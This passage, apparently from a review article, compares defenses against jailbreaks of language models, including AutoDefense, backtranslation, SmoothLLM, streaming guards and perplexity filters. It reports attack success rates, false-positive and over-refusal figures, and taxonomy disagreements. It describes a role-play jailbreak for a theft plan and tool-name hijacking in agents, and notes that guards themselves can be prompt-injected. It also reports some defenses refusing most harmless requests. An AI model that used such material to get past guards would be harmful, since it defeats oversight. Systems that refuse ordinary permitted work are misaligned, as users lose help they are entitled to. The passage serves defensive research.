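An outside test of older guards also gives reason for caution. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested several models protected by one of the first three versions of Llama Guard or by OpenAI's Moderation API. On the basic inputs, every combination gave harmful responses at most 5.3% of the time. On a harder set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses 82.6%, 86.8% and 77.7% of the time with the three versions of Llama Guard, while every model stayed below 5.3% with the Moderation API.

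The Moderation API did far worse in the test by Zeng and colleagues, where it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 55.7% to 53.8%. This may be because their questions covered many kinds of illegal activity for which the API had no category. OpenAI may also have improved the API between the two tests. Neither result shows whether the API or Llama Guard is better in general.

### AutoDefense

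AutoDefense splits the judgment of an answer among several instances of a language model, which Zeng and colleagues call agents. One component first puts the answer into a template with OpenAI's content policy. In the three-agent version, the work then proceeds as follows:

1. An intention analyzer describes the purpose of the answer.
2. A prompt analyzer guesses what plain request could have led to it.
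3. A judge uses both analyses to decide whether the answer is acceptable.

A coordinator tells each agent when to start. If the judge finds the answer acceptable, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the user receives a fixed refusal. The agents never receive the original prompt, because a jailbreak in it could mislead them too. The guessed prompt gives them some of the missing context without the attacker's wording.

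AutoDefense reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 55.7% to 7.9% when Llama-2-13B filled every role in the defense. Llama Guard reduced it to 29.4% when it read only the answer and to 21.3% when it also read the prompt. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced it to 22.3%.

A single agent that did all three steps in one reply reached 9.4%, so most of the benefit came from the steps rather than from dividing them among agents. Results for other checkers were mixed. The table shows the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and the share of harmless answers that each version wrongly blocked.

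| Model used as the checker | Attack success, one agent → three | Harmless answers blocked, one agent → three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% → 14.0% | 4.4% → 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.9% → 3.1% | 17.2% → 37.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% → 7.9% | 9.2% → 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.7% → 6.1% | 3.0% → 13.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3% → 22.8% | 4.0% → 0.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3% → 22.3% | 37.8% → 2.4% |

Zeng and colleagues tested nine checkers, and only four stopped more attacks with three agents than with one. For most of the others, the extra agents made the system more permissive, which reduced false positives but let more attacks through. Only Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-33B stopped more attacks and also produced fewer false positives. Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent to the overcautious Llama-2-7B system reduced its false positive rate from 37.3% to 6.8% but raised the attack success rate from 3.1%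 to 11.1%.

These experiments used models from 2023 and one main jailbreak. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such systems need tests on newer models and a wider range of attacks.

### Backtranslation

Backtranslation also guesses a prompt from the answer, but it gives that prompt to the target model and watches for a refusal. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, reasoned that most models are better at refusing plainly worded harmful requests than at rating the harmfulness of a text. The defense works as follows:

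1. The target model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it must choose the most harmful.
3. The system checks whether the guessed prompt fits the answer. If it doesn't fit, the system ignores the guess and releases the answer.
4. The target model receives the guessed prompt. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. If it doesn't refuse, the user gets the original answer unchanged.

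In one test, a jailbreak presented a theft as a role-play, and GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for it. A second model summarized the plan as the request "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused. GPT-3.5 had helped remove the role-play disguise by writing a plain answer, and the second model helped by describing that answer.

The third step prevents a bad guess from causing a refusal. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the target model assigns to the first *n* tokens of the original answer when it is given the guessed prompt. The system ignores the guess if

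(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n* ≤ −2.

This is the same as ignoring it when the answer's perplexity, given the guessed prompt, is at least *e*² (about 7.4). The calculation needs token probabilities, so Wang, Bai and colleagues used this step only with models whose weights are public.

The table compares backtranslation with other defenses on 50 harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates on GPT-3.5, for attacks made without access to the defense. In the "response check", the target model rates the harmfulness of its own answer. PAP is an attack that rewrites requests persuasively.

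| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Response check | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 30% | 22% | 34% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 36% | 36% | 28% | 4% | 2% |
| PAP | 92% | 80% | 62% | 70% | 30% |

Backtranslation did best or tied for best against every attack. On Vicuna-13B, it cut the success rates of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN from 92–96% to 2–6%. However, the scoring was lenient to the defenses. For every attack except PAP, GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

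The method depends on the target model's ability to refuse a plain request, so, like paraphrasing, it would probably do little to protect Alpaca-7B. Wang, Bai and colleagues also warn that the second model may fail to recognize an answer written in a cipher.

For harmless requests, the result depends on what the second model guesses. A good answer to the programmer's question about SIGTERM would recommend SIGKILL, a signal that a program can't ignore. The second model might then guess "How do I force a process to stop?", which contains neither "kill" nor "child" and is less likely to cause a refusal. But the instruction to choose the most harmful request could make it guess something more sinister. On MT-Bench's scale of 1 to 10, backtranslation lowered GPT-3.5's average from 8.71 to 8.60 and Vicuna's from 6.80 to 6.34. Without the third step, Vicuna's score was 6.11.

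### Is a self-check independent evidence?

If a target model gives harmful answers to a share *a* of attacks, and the checker misses a share *b* of those answers, the attack success rate is

*a* × *b*.

The formula works only if *b* is measured on answers that the attacks produced. An operator who measures *b* on other harmful text assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the target model's. This assumption is doubtful when one model does both jobs, because whatever caused its mistake in writing the answer may cause another when it checks.

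The AutoDefense experiments suggest that a model can still check itself well. Dividing the final attack success rates by the original 55.7% shows that LLM Self Defense missed 78% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard, given both prompt and answer, missed 38%. A single AutoDefense agent running on GPT-3.5 missed only 13% of GPT-3.5's harmful answers. The same agent on Llama-2-13B missed 17%, so using a different model was no advantage here. The agent's detailed instructions, and the fact that it read the answer without the jailbreak, may have mattered more than which model it ran on.

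Wang examined the role of context in a panel of tests on four models, using a threat different from jailbreaking. AI agents often call tools by name, and an attacker may change what a name such as "calculate" refers to. The altered tool can then plant a false fact, a preference or an instruction that affects later answers. The user hasn't done anything wrong, and the resulting answer may just recommend Python every time. Success rates in this setting don't carry over to jailbreaks, but the panel tests whether a model can detect an outside influence on its own answer.

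With no defense, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's answers showed the planted influence. Asking the model to check its answer in the same conversation did not change this rate. A pattern-based filter on the output reduced it to 25%, and running each tool call in a separate context reduced it to 50%.

Wang ran each condition 100 times, but this covered only four scenarios, with 25 runs each. Rates of 75%, 50% and 25% are what one would expect if every scenario gave the same result each time, so the evidence may amount to little more than four cases. Self-reflection lowered the rate on two other models, from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 100% to 80% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 70% to 80%, but that is a difference of two runs out of 20.

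In a separate experiment, the check ran in a new conversation without the planted material. The rate of affected answers from GPT-4o-mini fell from 50% to 25%, and all eight models tested improved, by 20% to 79%. An external check reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate to zero. But Wang describes that check as an upper bound because it relies on trusted reference answers, so the result doesn't show that a different model is a better judge.

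A self-check can therefore add evidence, but it adds much less if the attacker's text is still in the model's context. LLM Self Defense, AutoDefense and backtranslation all give the checker a new prompt. The checker still isn't completely isolated from the attack, because the answer may contain instructions. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that even Llama Guard, a separate model, may be vulnerable to prompt injection.

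### Checking an answer as it appears

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, a practice known as streaming. An operator who checks only finished answers must either give up streaming or let users read unchecked text. The operator can instead check the answer during generation, as Constitutional Classifiers, a defense for a frontier model, do.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that first checks the prompt and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The application decides whether to stop. HaloGuard 2.0 assigns each token a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It signals a stop if one probability reaches 0.975, which can catch a very short harmful answer, or if two in a row reach 0.70, which catches a gradual drift. For example, if the first five probabilities were 0.10, 0.82,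 0.30, 0.74 and 0.78, it would ignore the isolated 0.82 and stop at the fifth token.

Partial answers are harder to judge than complete ones. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The rest could be a refusal, a textbook summary or a dangerous procedure. A guard that stops the answer at this point may cut off a harmless explanation, but waiting for more text may let part of the procedure through.

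Guards trained on complete answers are poorly prepared to judge unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, therefore trained a monitor with labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, about as good as checks on the full text, after it had processed an average of 18% of each answer. In a 300-token answer, that is 54 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which a user could already have read.

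Standard scoring can hide how late a guard acts. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as flagged if a streaming guard triggers at any point, so a guard that stops a dangerous answer at the last token gets the same credit as one that stops it at the first. Checking many tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly triggered on 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

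The operator still has to choose what the user sees while the check runs. Holding back the entire answer keeps the user from seeing any text the guard flags, but it makes the user wait. Showing each token immediately avoids the wait, but *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes that users may see some harmful text before a monitor stops it. The application can remove that text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. An operator could also display the answer a sentence or two behind what the model has generated, which gives the guard more context before each part appears.

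The best choice depends on the type of harm. The first 40 words of a long technical procedure may be useless without the rest, so stopping the answer midway can prevent most of the damage. A racist insult or encouragement to commit suicide may do its harm in the first sentence, before the defense can withdraw it.

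## Do the published classifications agree, and where do mixed methods belong?

The published classifications mostly agree about defenses that do one thing at one point in the chain, but they disagree about defenses that combine several steps. For example, five of the research teams discussed below classify SmoothLLM, which alters copies of the prompt and then votes on the answers. Two put it with defenses that act on the prompt, two with defenses that act on the answer, and one with other methods that perturb text or run in several rounds.

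### Six ways to divide the defenses

Zhang and colleagues sort their eleven defenses into four families. The perplexity filter is the only rule-based check. Llama Guard and Self-Exam (their name for LLM Self Defense) are classified as output reflection. SmoothLLM and retokenization are grouped under perturbation and multi-round methods. The other six, from self-reminders to SelfDefend, fall under input reflection and alignment. If a defense combines several ideas, they classify it by its "primary operational bottleneck", the step most responsible for its running time and side effects.

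Wang and colleagues don't give each guardrail a single class. They describe it along six dimensions:

- the stage at which it acts (before, during or after the target model's processing)
- its technique (a rule, a statistical model or a language model)
- how much text it judges at once (tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or a whole conversation)
- whether it alters the input or only analyzes it
- whether it works without access to the target model's internals
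- whether it explains its verdicts

Even if each guardrail had only one value on each dimension, the six dimensions would allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations, and the paper's table lists only 45 guardrails. The dimensions also overlap, since almost all guardrails that act during processing use statistical models. Describing a guardrail on all six dimensions is therefore informative, but may leave few others to compare it with.

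Their paper is an "SoK", or systematization of knowledge, a kind of survey common in computer security. Two other SoKs divide the defenses differently. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) first divides them by the defender's goal. Detection flags a suspicious prompt, answer or internal state without changing it, whereas mitigation intervenes to neutralize the risk. The paper then subdivides both groups by where the defense acts and what it does there. A method receives every label that applies, because a single label could hide a combination. The first division is hard to maintain because a system that detects an attack usually blocks it as well. For example, a simple output filter in the paper's experiments has one label for detection and another for mitigation.

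*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses into five deployment stages: pre-filter, system prompt, fine-tuning, intra-process and post-filter. Xu and colleagues assign each method to one stage according to its dominant mechanism. Meta-defenses belong to the pre-filter, system-prompt and post-filter stages. But they define a pre-filter as a screen that detects and blocks malicious prompts, so paraphrasing has no obvious place.

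CASCADE, a procedure for testing combinations of defenses presented in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), has six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. An input guard and an input modification both act on the prompt before the target model reads it, so they differ in function rather than timing. The two output stages are harder to separate, because output refinement can inspect, revise or reject an answer, and an output guard can also reject one. Luo and Han adapted their stages from earlier schemes, including that of Wang and colleagues, so any agreement between those two schemes is partly a result of that borrowing.

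The last of the six schemes extends a taxonomy of attacks and defenses that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies and adds categories to that taxonomy. The NIST taxonomy mostly divides defenses by whether they apply during training, evaluation or deployment. It also has a group defined by threat, for defenses against indirect prompt injection, and a group of "indirect mitigations" for methods that don't fit elsewhere. This last group includes training-data cleaning, although that takes place before or during training.

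In NIST's terms, most meta-defenses are deployment-time interventions. NIST's original categories include modifying the input and aggregating output from multiple prompts. Correia and colleagues add categories for filtering inputs and outputs, self-reflection, and perturbing characters, tokens or sentences. Unlike Willison, NIST treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, so this scheme covers both threats.

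### The same ten methods in each scheme

The table places ten methods in all six schemes. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's categories. The other placements are the researchers' own.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han | Correia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rule-based check | Before; statistical model | Output filtering (altered version) | Pre-filter | Input guard | Filtering* |
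| Llama Guard | Output reflection | Before and after; language model | Input and output detection* | Pre-filter | Output guard | Filtering* |
| Paraphrase | Input reflection | Not a guardrail* | Prompt modification | No clear place* | Input modification* | Sentence perturbation* |
| Self-reminder | Input reflection | Not a guardrail* | Safety prompt* | System prompt | Input modification | Prompt instruction* |
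| In-context defense | Input reflection | Not a guardrail* | Safety prompt* | System prompt* | Input modification | Prompt instruction* |
| SmoothLLM | Perturbation | After; rule | Prompt modification | Post-filter | Input modification | Aggregating outputs* |
| Erase-and-check | Perturbation* | Before; statistical model | Prompt modification | Pre-filter | Input guard* | Filtering or token perturbation* |
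| SelfDefend | Input reflection | Before; language model | Intention detection* | Pre-filter* | Input guard* | Filtering or self-reflection* |
| LLM Self Defense | Output reflection | After; language model | Self-evaluation* | Post-filter* | Output guard or refinement* | Self-reflection* |
| Backtranslation | Output reflection* | After; language model* | Prompt modification and self-evaluation | Post-filter* | Output refinement | Self-reflection* |

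There is little disagreement about self-reminders and in-context defense. Researchers use different names for the class, but both methods add text that the target model receives before it answers. Wang and colleagues' scheme covers only guardrails, so it leaves both methods out.

Classifications place Llama Guard differently because an operator can have it read prompts, answers or both. Luo and Han test it only on answers, but they use WildGuard, a similar guard model, on both prompts and answers. Xu and colleagues allow one stage per method and put Llama Guard among the pre-filters. The two groups don't disagree about how the guard works, but a classification of Llama Guard is incomplete unless it specifies where the guard is installed.

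Zhang and colleagues call the perplexity filter rule-based, while Wang and colleagues call it model-based. Both labels are defensible because they describe different steps of the filter. A language model produces the score, and a fixed threshold then determines the verdict.

Hong and colleagues list the perplexity filter under output filtering because their software contains a different defense with the same name. Their version generates five candidate answers, scores each with the target model, and returns the most predictable one if its mean loss is at most 0.5. Otherwise it refuses. This loss limit is equivalent to a limit of *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, on perplexity, the measure used for input filters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the original method checks prompts and scores them with a separate model. Their results therefore don't measure how well the original filter works.

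A seventh scheme, in the preprint *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), divides methods by whether they exercise control around the model, inside it, or across several cooperating models. It separates guardrails, which inspect inputs and outputs, from "context engineering", the design of what the model reads. But it puts perplexity checks under context engineering, together with paraphrasing and semantic smoothing. Perplexity checks are guardrails by the preprint's own definition, because they inspect an input and add nothing to the context.

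### Methods that fit more than one class

SmoothLLM has to both alter characters in the prompt and take a vote among the model's answers. Without the alterations, it would send the same attack to the model several times, and if it skipped the vote, it would be a single-copy perturbation like retokenization. Xu and colleagues classify it as a post-filter, which omits the changes to the prompt, while Luo and Han classify it as input modification, which omits the vote. An operator who relied on either label might plan for access to only the prompt or only the answers, when the defense needs both.

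Wang and colleagues describe SmoothLLM more fully, because they can record that it acts after the model and also alters the input. But they classify its technique as rule-based because it uses a keyword list to judge the answers, while they classify semantic smoothing, which uses the same kind of vote, as based on a language model. Replacing SmoothLLM's keyword list with a language model would therefore change its technique label, even if the perturbation and the vote stayed the same.

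A method can have several labels, but it doesn't always get every one that fits. Hong and colleagues give SmoothLLM only one, prompt modification. They also test JailGuard, which sends altered versions of a prompt to the model and looks for an attack by measuring how much the answers differ. JailGuard gets two labels, but both describe how it handles outputs, not how it changes the prompt. SmoothLLM and JailGuard therefore share no label, although both alter prompts and compare answers.

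Backtranslation infers a likely request from an answer and checks whether the target model refuses that request. Hong and colleagues label it both prompt modification and self-evaluation. The first label is misleading because the target model has already read and answered the original prompt, including any jailbreak in it, and the new prompt only tests that answer. Luo and Han mention backtranslation under output refinement. The standard version never revises the answer, but the label fits because their definition of refinement allows rejecting an answer.

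Erase-and-check is an input check that uses perturbation to detect harmful prompts. Like SmoothLLM, it makes many altered copies of a prompt, but it sends its shortened copies only to a safety filter. Xu and colleagues likewise classify it as a pre-filter. Hong and colleagues place it under prompt modification, which is part of mitigation, although it fits their definition of detection better because it flags a prompt without changing what the target model reads.

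SelfDefend also gives a verdict on the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues group it with methods that steer the target model through reflection, rewritten instructions or safety cues. The other five methods in this group change the target model's input before it answers. In SelfDefend, the target model receives the user's prompt unchanged, without the second model's analysis. The method in the group most similar to SelfDefend is intention analysis. Like one version of SelfDefend, it has a model state the user's intention, but it gives no verdict.

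SelfDefend also shows that "stage" can mean either which text a defense examines or when the defense runs. Wang and colleagues say SelfDefend acts before the model, which is correct in the first sense because it examines the input. But the check runs while the target model is already writing, so a classification by time would group SelfDefend with methods that inspect the model's hidden states during generation. Classifying defenses by the text they examine avoids this odd grouping.

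### Two classifications in one paper

Zhang and colleagues also classify defenses inconsistently within their own paper, describing six strategies in the background section but using the four families in the experiments. The table shows how each classification groups the eleven methods.

| Strategy in the background section | Methods | Family in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check of input | Perplexity filter | Rule-based check |
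| Cross-reflection of output | Llama Guard | Output reflection |
| Perturbation | Retokenization, SmoothLLM | Perturbation and multi-round |
| In-context examples | In-context defense | Input reflection and alignment |
| Safe instruction and self-evaluation | Goal prioritization, self-reminder | Input reflection and alignment |
| Safe instruction and self-evaluation | Self-Exam | Output reflection |
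| Intention and self-reflection | Intention analysis, SelfDefend, paraphrase | Input reflection and alignment |

Most of the change comes from merging three prompt-side strategies into one family. But Self-Exam moves from a group of safety instructions to a group of output checks. Grouping it with safety instructions makes some sense, since it works by giving a model a written instruction. However, that instruction is to judge whether a finished answer is harmful, while the instructions in goal prioritization and self-reminders are about how the target model should write the answer.

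The second placement is better and follows from Zhang and colleagues' own rule, because Self-Exam's main extra computation is a second model call to examine the answer. They state the bottleneck rule right after listing the six strategies, so they should have classified Self-Exam as an output check from the start. Their results still use categories from the old scheme. They report that cross-reflection and in-context defenses, which are not among the four families, usually balance safety and usability better than rule-based or highly conservative self-reflective methods. Anyone who cites a result for one of their categories needs to check which version it refers to.

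### Should the main bottleneck decide?

The bottleneck rule assigns every method to exactly one family, so researchers can average results by family without counting any method twice. Under the multiple labels of Hong and colleagues, backtranslation would count toward the averages for two groups. The bottleneck rule is based on cost, so it also draws attention to something that matters to operators.

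The rule assigns a defense to the family of its bottleneck, the step that uses the most resources. That step can change with the hardware, the settings and the resource being measured, so the same method can fall into different families in different installations.

Suppose a version of SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt and uses a language model to judge the answers. In this invented example, the target model takes 2 seconds per answer and the judge takes 0.3 seconds to read one. If one machine handles the copies in turn, the answers take 20 seconds and the judging takes 3, so the repeated runs are the bottleneck. With ten machines for the target model, all the answers are ready after 2 seconds, but a single judge still takes 3 seconds to read them in turn, so output checking becomes the bottleneck. A researcher who classified the defense by delay would therefore move it to another family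 when the operator added machines, while one who measured total computing time would not, because most of that time is still spent on the answers.

Zhang and colleagues count the tokens a defense uses. This count doesn't depend on the number of machines, but it does depend on the defense's settings. Erase-and-check, which they did not test, is an example. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and the defense deletes at most one token from the end. The filter reads 50 tokens for the full prompt and 49 for the shortened copy, so checking the full prompt takes slightly more tokens. If the defense deletes up to two tokens, the shortened copies contain 49 + 48 = 97 tokens, more than the full prompt. Under the bottleneck rule, this change would move erase-and-check from input check to multi-round perturbation, although it still does the same thing.

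The rule also combines two criteria that can conflict, running time and side effects. In SmoothLLM, the number of copies determines most of the running time, while the share of altered characters independently determines how much the prompt is damaged. Both steps fall into the same family here. But in a defense that combined a slow output check with a damaging paraphrase, the steps would fall into different families, and the rule doesn't specify which criterion takes priority.

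The families also don't always follow the rule. Retokenization alters one copy of the prompt and runs the target model once, but it belongs to the "multi-round" family. The input reflection and alignment family includes both self-reminders, which add a few words to the prompt, and SelfDefend, which calls a second model, although their bottlenecks have little in common.

Defining classes of defenses by the resources they use also risks circular reasoning, because the classes will then differ in resource use partly by definition. The comparison is more informative when researchers define the classes by what the methods do and measure resource use separately.

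Xu and colleagues classify defenses by "dominant mechanism", which avoids the dependence on hardware, but they give no procedure for deciding which mechanism dominates. They classify SmoothLLM by its vote, while Luo and Han, who also assign it to one stage, classify it by its altered prompt.

### A grid of places and actions

It is better to classify mixed methods by where they act and what they do there. The grid below is a synthesis of the published schemes, not taken from any one of them. A method can fit in more than one cell.

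| Where it acts | Gives a verdict | Replaces text | Adds text | Compares runs of the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | Perplexity filter, Llama Guard, erase-and-check, SelfDefend | Paraphrase, SmoothLLM | Self-reminder, in-context defense | – |
| On the answer | Llama Guard, LLM Self Defense | – | – | SmoothLLM, backtranslation |

The "gives a verdict" column covers defenses that judge a single prompt or answer and allow or block it. A defense "replaces" or "adds" text only if it changes what the target model reads when writing the answer the user receives, or changes that answer afterwards. It "compares runs" if its decision depends on how the target model responds to more than one version of a request.

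Under these definitions, erase-and-check has one cell because its shortened prompts never reach the target model. Backtranslation also has one, because the user never receives the target model's answer to the guessed prompt. SmoothLLM has two because the user receives an answer to one of the altered copies. The SmoothLLM variant that uses the copies only for the vote would not belong in the "replaces text" column when it released an answer to the original prompt. Neither would Cao and colleagues' random masking, which deletes tokens from test copies but releases the answer to the original prompt.

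An operator can use this distinction to tell whether a defense can damage a harmless question before the target model answers it. Wang and colleagues' distinction between altering the input and only analyzing it does not help with this, because erase-and-check and SmoothLLM both count as altering it. If a programmer's question passes erase-and-check, the target model answers it as written, but with SmoothLLM the model may answer a version in which "SIGTERM" is misspelled.

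Llama Guard's two cells mean something different from SmoothLLM's. An operator can install Llama Guard in either place and have a complete defense, but SmoothLLM needs both of its steps. A published table could show this by writing "or" between Llama Guard's cells and "and" between SmoothLLM's.

The cells for replacing or adding text in the answer are empty because none of the ten methods chosen here does either. Such defenses are possible, and the definitions by Xu and colleagues and by Luo and Han both allow for revising an answer.

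In the grid, a method can belong to more than one class. A researcher who wants to average over groups can treat a combination, such as "replaces the prompt and compares answers", as a separate group, but many of these groups will contain only one or two methods. The grid also doesn't record what makes the judgment. A perplexity filter and SelfDefend share a cell, although the filter computes a score and SelfDefend has a language model interpret the request. Wang and colleagues' technique dimension makes that distinction, and their dimension for the amount of text separates a guard that reads one prompt from one that reads the whole conversation. An operator choosing between two methods in the same cell would need both dimensions.

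## Does a defense's class predict what it costs?

A defense's class predicts some of its drawbacks. A method that runs the target model several times needs several times the computing power, a check on the finished answer has to wait for that answer, and a method that replaces the prompt can lose details from it. But how often a defense refuses harmless requests depends much more on its threshold, its instructions and the judging model than on its class.

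Zhang and colleagues measured these side effects for eleven defenses on six models with public weights. They describe the models as having 7 to 9 billion parameters, although Phi-3.5-mini has about 4 billion and DeepSeek-V2-Lite about 16 billion. They measured refusals with XSTest and real user queries from the Open Assistant collection. They measured accuracy on three of the models, using math word problems (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit (IFEval).

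The table shows results for Mistral-7B. "Unsafe accepted" is the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the system did not refuse. The next two columns count only full refusals of harmless requests.

| Defense | Family | Unsafe accepted | Safe XSTest refused | Open Assistant refused | GSM8K | IFEval | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 51% | 12.3 |
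| Perplexity filter | Rule-based check | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 50% | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard | Output reflection | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% | 50% | 12.3 |
| LLM Self Defense | Output reflection | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% | 50% | 13.7 |
| SelfDefend | Input reflection | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 19% | 13.1 |
| Intention analysis | Input reflection | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% | 34% | 10.3 |
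| Goal prioritization | Input reflection | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 37% | 9.7 |
| In-context defense | Input reflection | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% | 53% | 8.6 |
| Self-reminder | Input reflection | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% | 51% | 9.2 |
| Paraphrase | Input reflection | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32% | 19% | 18.0 |
| SmoothLLM | Perturbation | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 45% | 74.8 |
| Retokenization | Perturbation | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 24% | 9.1 |

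### What the safety test measured

The unsafe prompts in XSTest are plainly worded questions, not jailbreaks, so the safety column shows how each system handles direct harmful requests, not how well it resists attacks. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM are at a particular disadvantage. They are designed to counter gibberish strings, which these prompts don't contain, so the test measures their drawbacks but almost none of their benefits.

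A model can also accept an unsafe prompt without giving harmful help. Paraphrasing raised the share of unsafe prompts accepted by Llama-3.1-8B from 7.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent, but that alone would not explain the increase. The paraphrase may have softened wording that would have triggered a refusal. Some of the additional replies counted as acceptances may also have been harmless comments on a garbled question, like the digression about voting rights in the black beans example.

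A difference of two percentage points in the table can arise without any effect of the defense. Llama Guard can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it should never raise the acceptance rate, but the rate for DeepSeek rose from 18.1% to 20.1% with Llama Guard installed. The model probably wrote different answers on the second run, or the language model that labeled the replies was inconsistent.

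The paper's sample sizes also need correcting. It reports 250 unsafe and 200 safe XSTest prompts, but these counts are apparently reversed, since an acceptance rate of 0.5% corresponds to one prompt in 200 and a refusal rate of 0.4% to one in 250. For Open Assistant, it reports 1,000 queries, but the percentages fit a sample of about 254.

### Refusals differ most within a family

SelfDefend and paraphrasing belong to the same family in this study, but their results are close to opposite extremes, so an average for the family would describe neither. On Mistral, SelfDefend refused 99% of unsafe prompts and 81% of safe ones. Paraphrasing refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts but let through more unsafe ones than the undefended model did.

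SelfDefend's result also depends heavily on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts to 1.5%, nearly as low as on Mistral, but refused only 17.2% of safe prompts. The difference probably comes from the judging, since a weak model may flag almost everything. In the earlier test with GPT-4 as the judge, SelfDefend's direct version lowered the answer rate on ordinary instructions by less than three percentage points.

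Output reflection defenses also differ in how much they increase over-refusal. LLM Self Defense raised full refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 4.8% to 19.2% on Llama and from 8.0% to 21.6% on Qwen2, although Zhang and colleagues rate the family's effect on over-refusal as negligible. Their rating does fit Llama Guard, the family's other member.

The perplexity filter fully refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of the Open Assistant queries on each of the six models. The rates are similar because the filter scores the prompt without using the target model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rule-based checks are the most prone to over-refusal, but the perplexity filter is the only rule-based check they tested.

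A different threshold gives the opposite result. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of harmful requests, and their perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate of the thirteen guardrail configurations they compared. But on Llama-3-8B, it let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight kinds of attack. The same method can therefore rank best or worst on over-refusal, depending on the threshold an operator chooses.

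### Accuracy depends on the task

The perplexity filter left GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores unchanged on the three models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance best. But it refused more than 40% of real user queries, so that conclusion is hard to apply outside the tests. Alon and Kamfonas found that short and misspelled prompts tend to have high perplexity, so the filter handles them badly. Users often write such prompts, but the accuracy tests contained few of them because exam questions are usually complete, carefully edited sentences.

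Replacing the prompt has a more predictable effect. Paraphrasing reduced IFEval scores from 75% to 18% on Llama, from 51% to 19% on Mistral and from 54% to 19% on Qwen2. If a user asks for exactly three paragraphs without commas, a paraphrase can easily drop one of those conditions. Retokenization roughly halved the scores on Llama and Mistral.

Defenses that only add text don't have this problem, and self-reminders and in-context defense changed IFEval scores by at most about two points. But adding text can disrupt answers in other ways. Goal prioritization reduced GSM8K accuracy from 81% to 8% on Llama and from 80% to 2% on Qwen2, though only from 55% to 48% on Mistral. The large drops probably have more to do with the required format, "internal thoughts" followed by a final response, than with arithmetic. The models may have stopped showing their working, or the scoring program may have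 failed to find the answer.

The strangest result came with Llama Guard, which did not affect GSM8K accuracy, while Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro health questions fell from 53% to 15%. A check that only passes or blocks answers would have to block about 70% of the correct ones to cause this drop. The guard refused hardly any safe XSTest prompts on the models with reported results, so an error in processing or scoring the answers seems at least as likely as excessive caution. The guard's category for controlled substances might explain some blocked health answers, but not the fall from 31% to 9% on law questions.

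### Tokens, delay and energy

SmoothLLM raised Llama's average output from 504 to 3,016 tokens, its delay from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and its energy use from 3,005 to 17,883 joules, each about a sixfold increase. Output also grew about sixfold on the other five models, as expected if the defense generated about six answers per question. This overhead comes directly from running the target model repeatedly, so an operator could halve it by using half as many copies of each prompt, with some loss of protection.

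Retokenization, the other member of SmoothLLM's family, made answers slightly faster. An operator who looked only at the family average would miss the difference that matters most to their budget.

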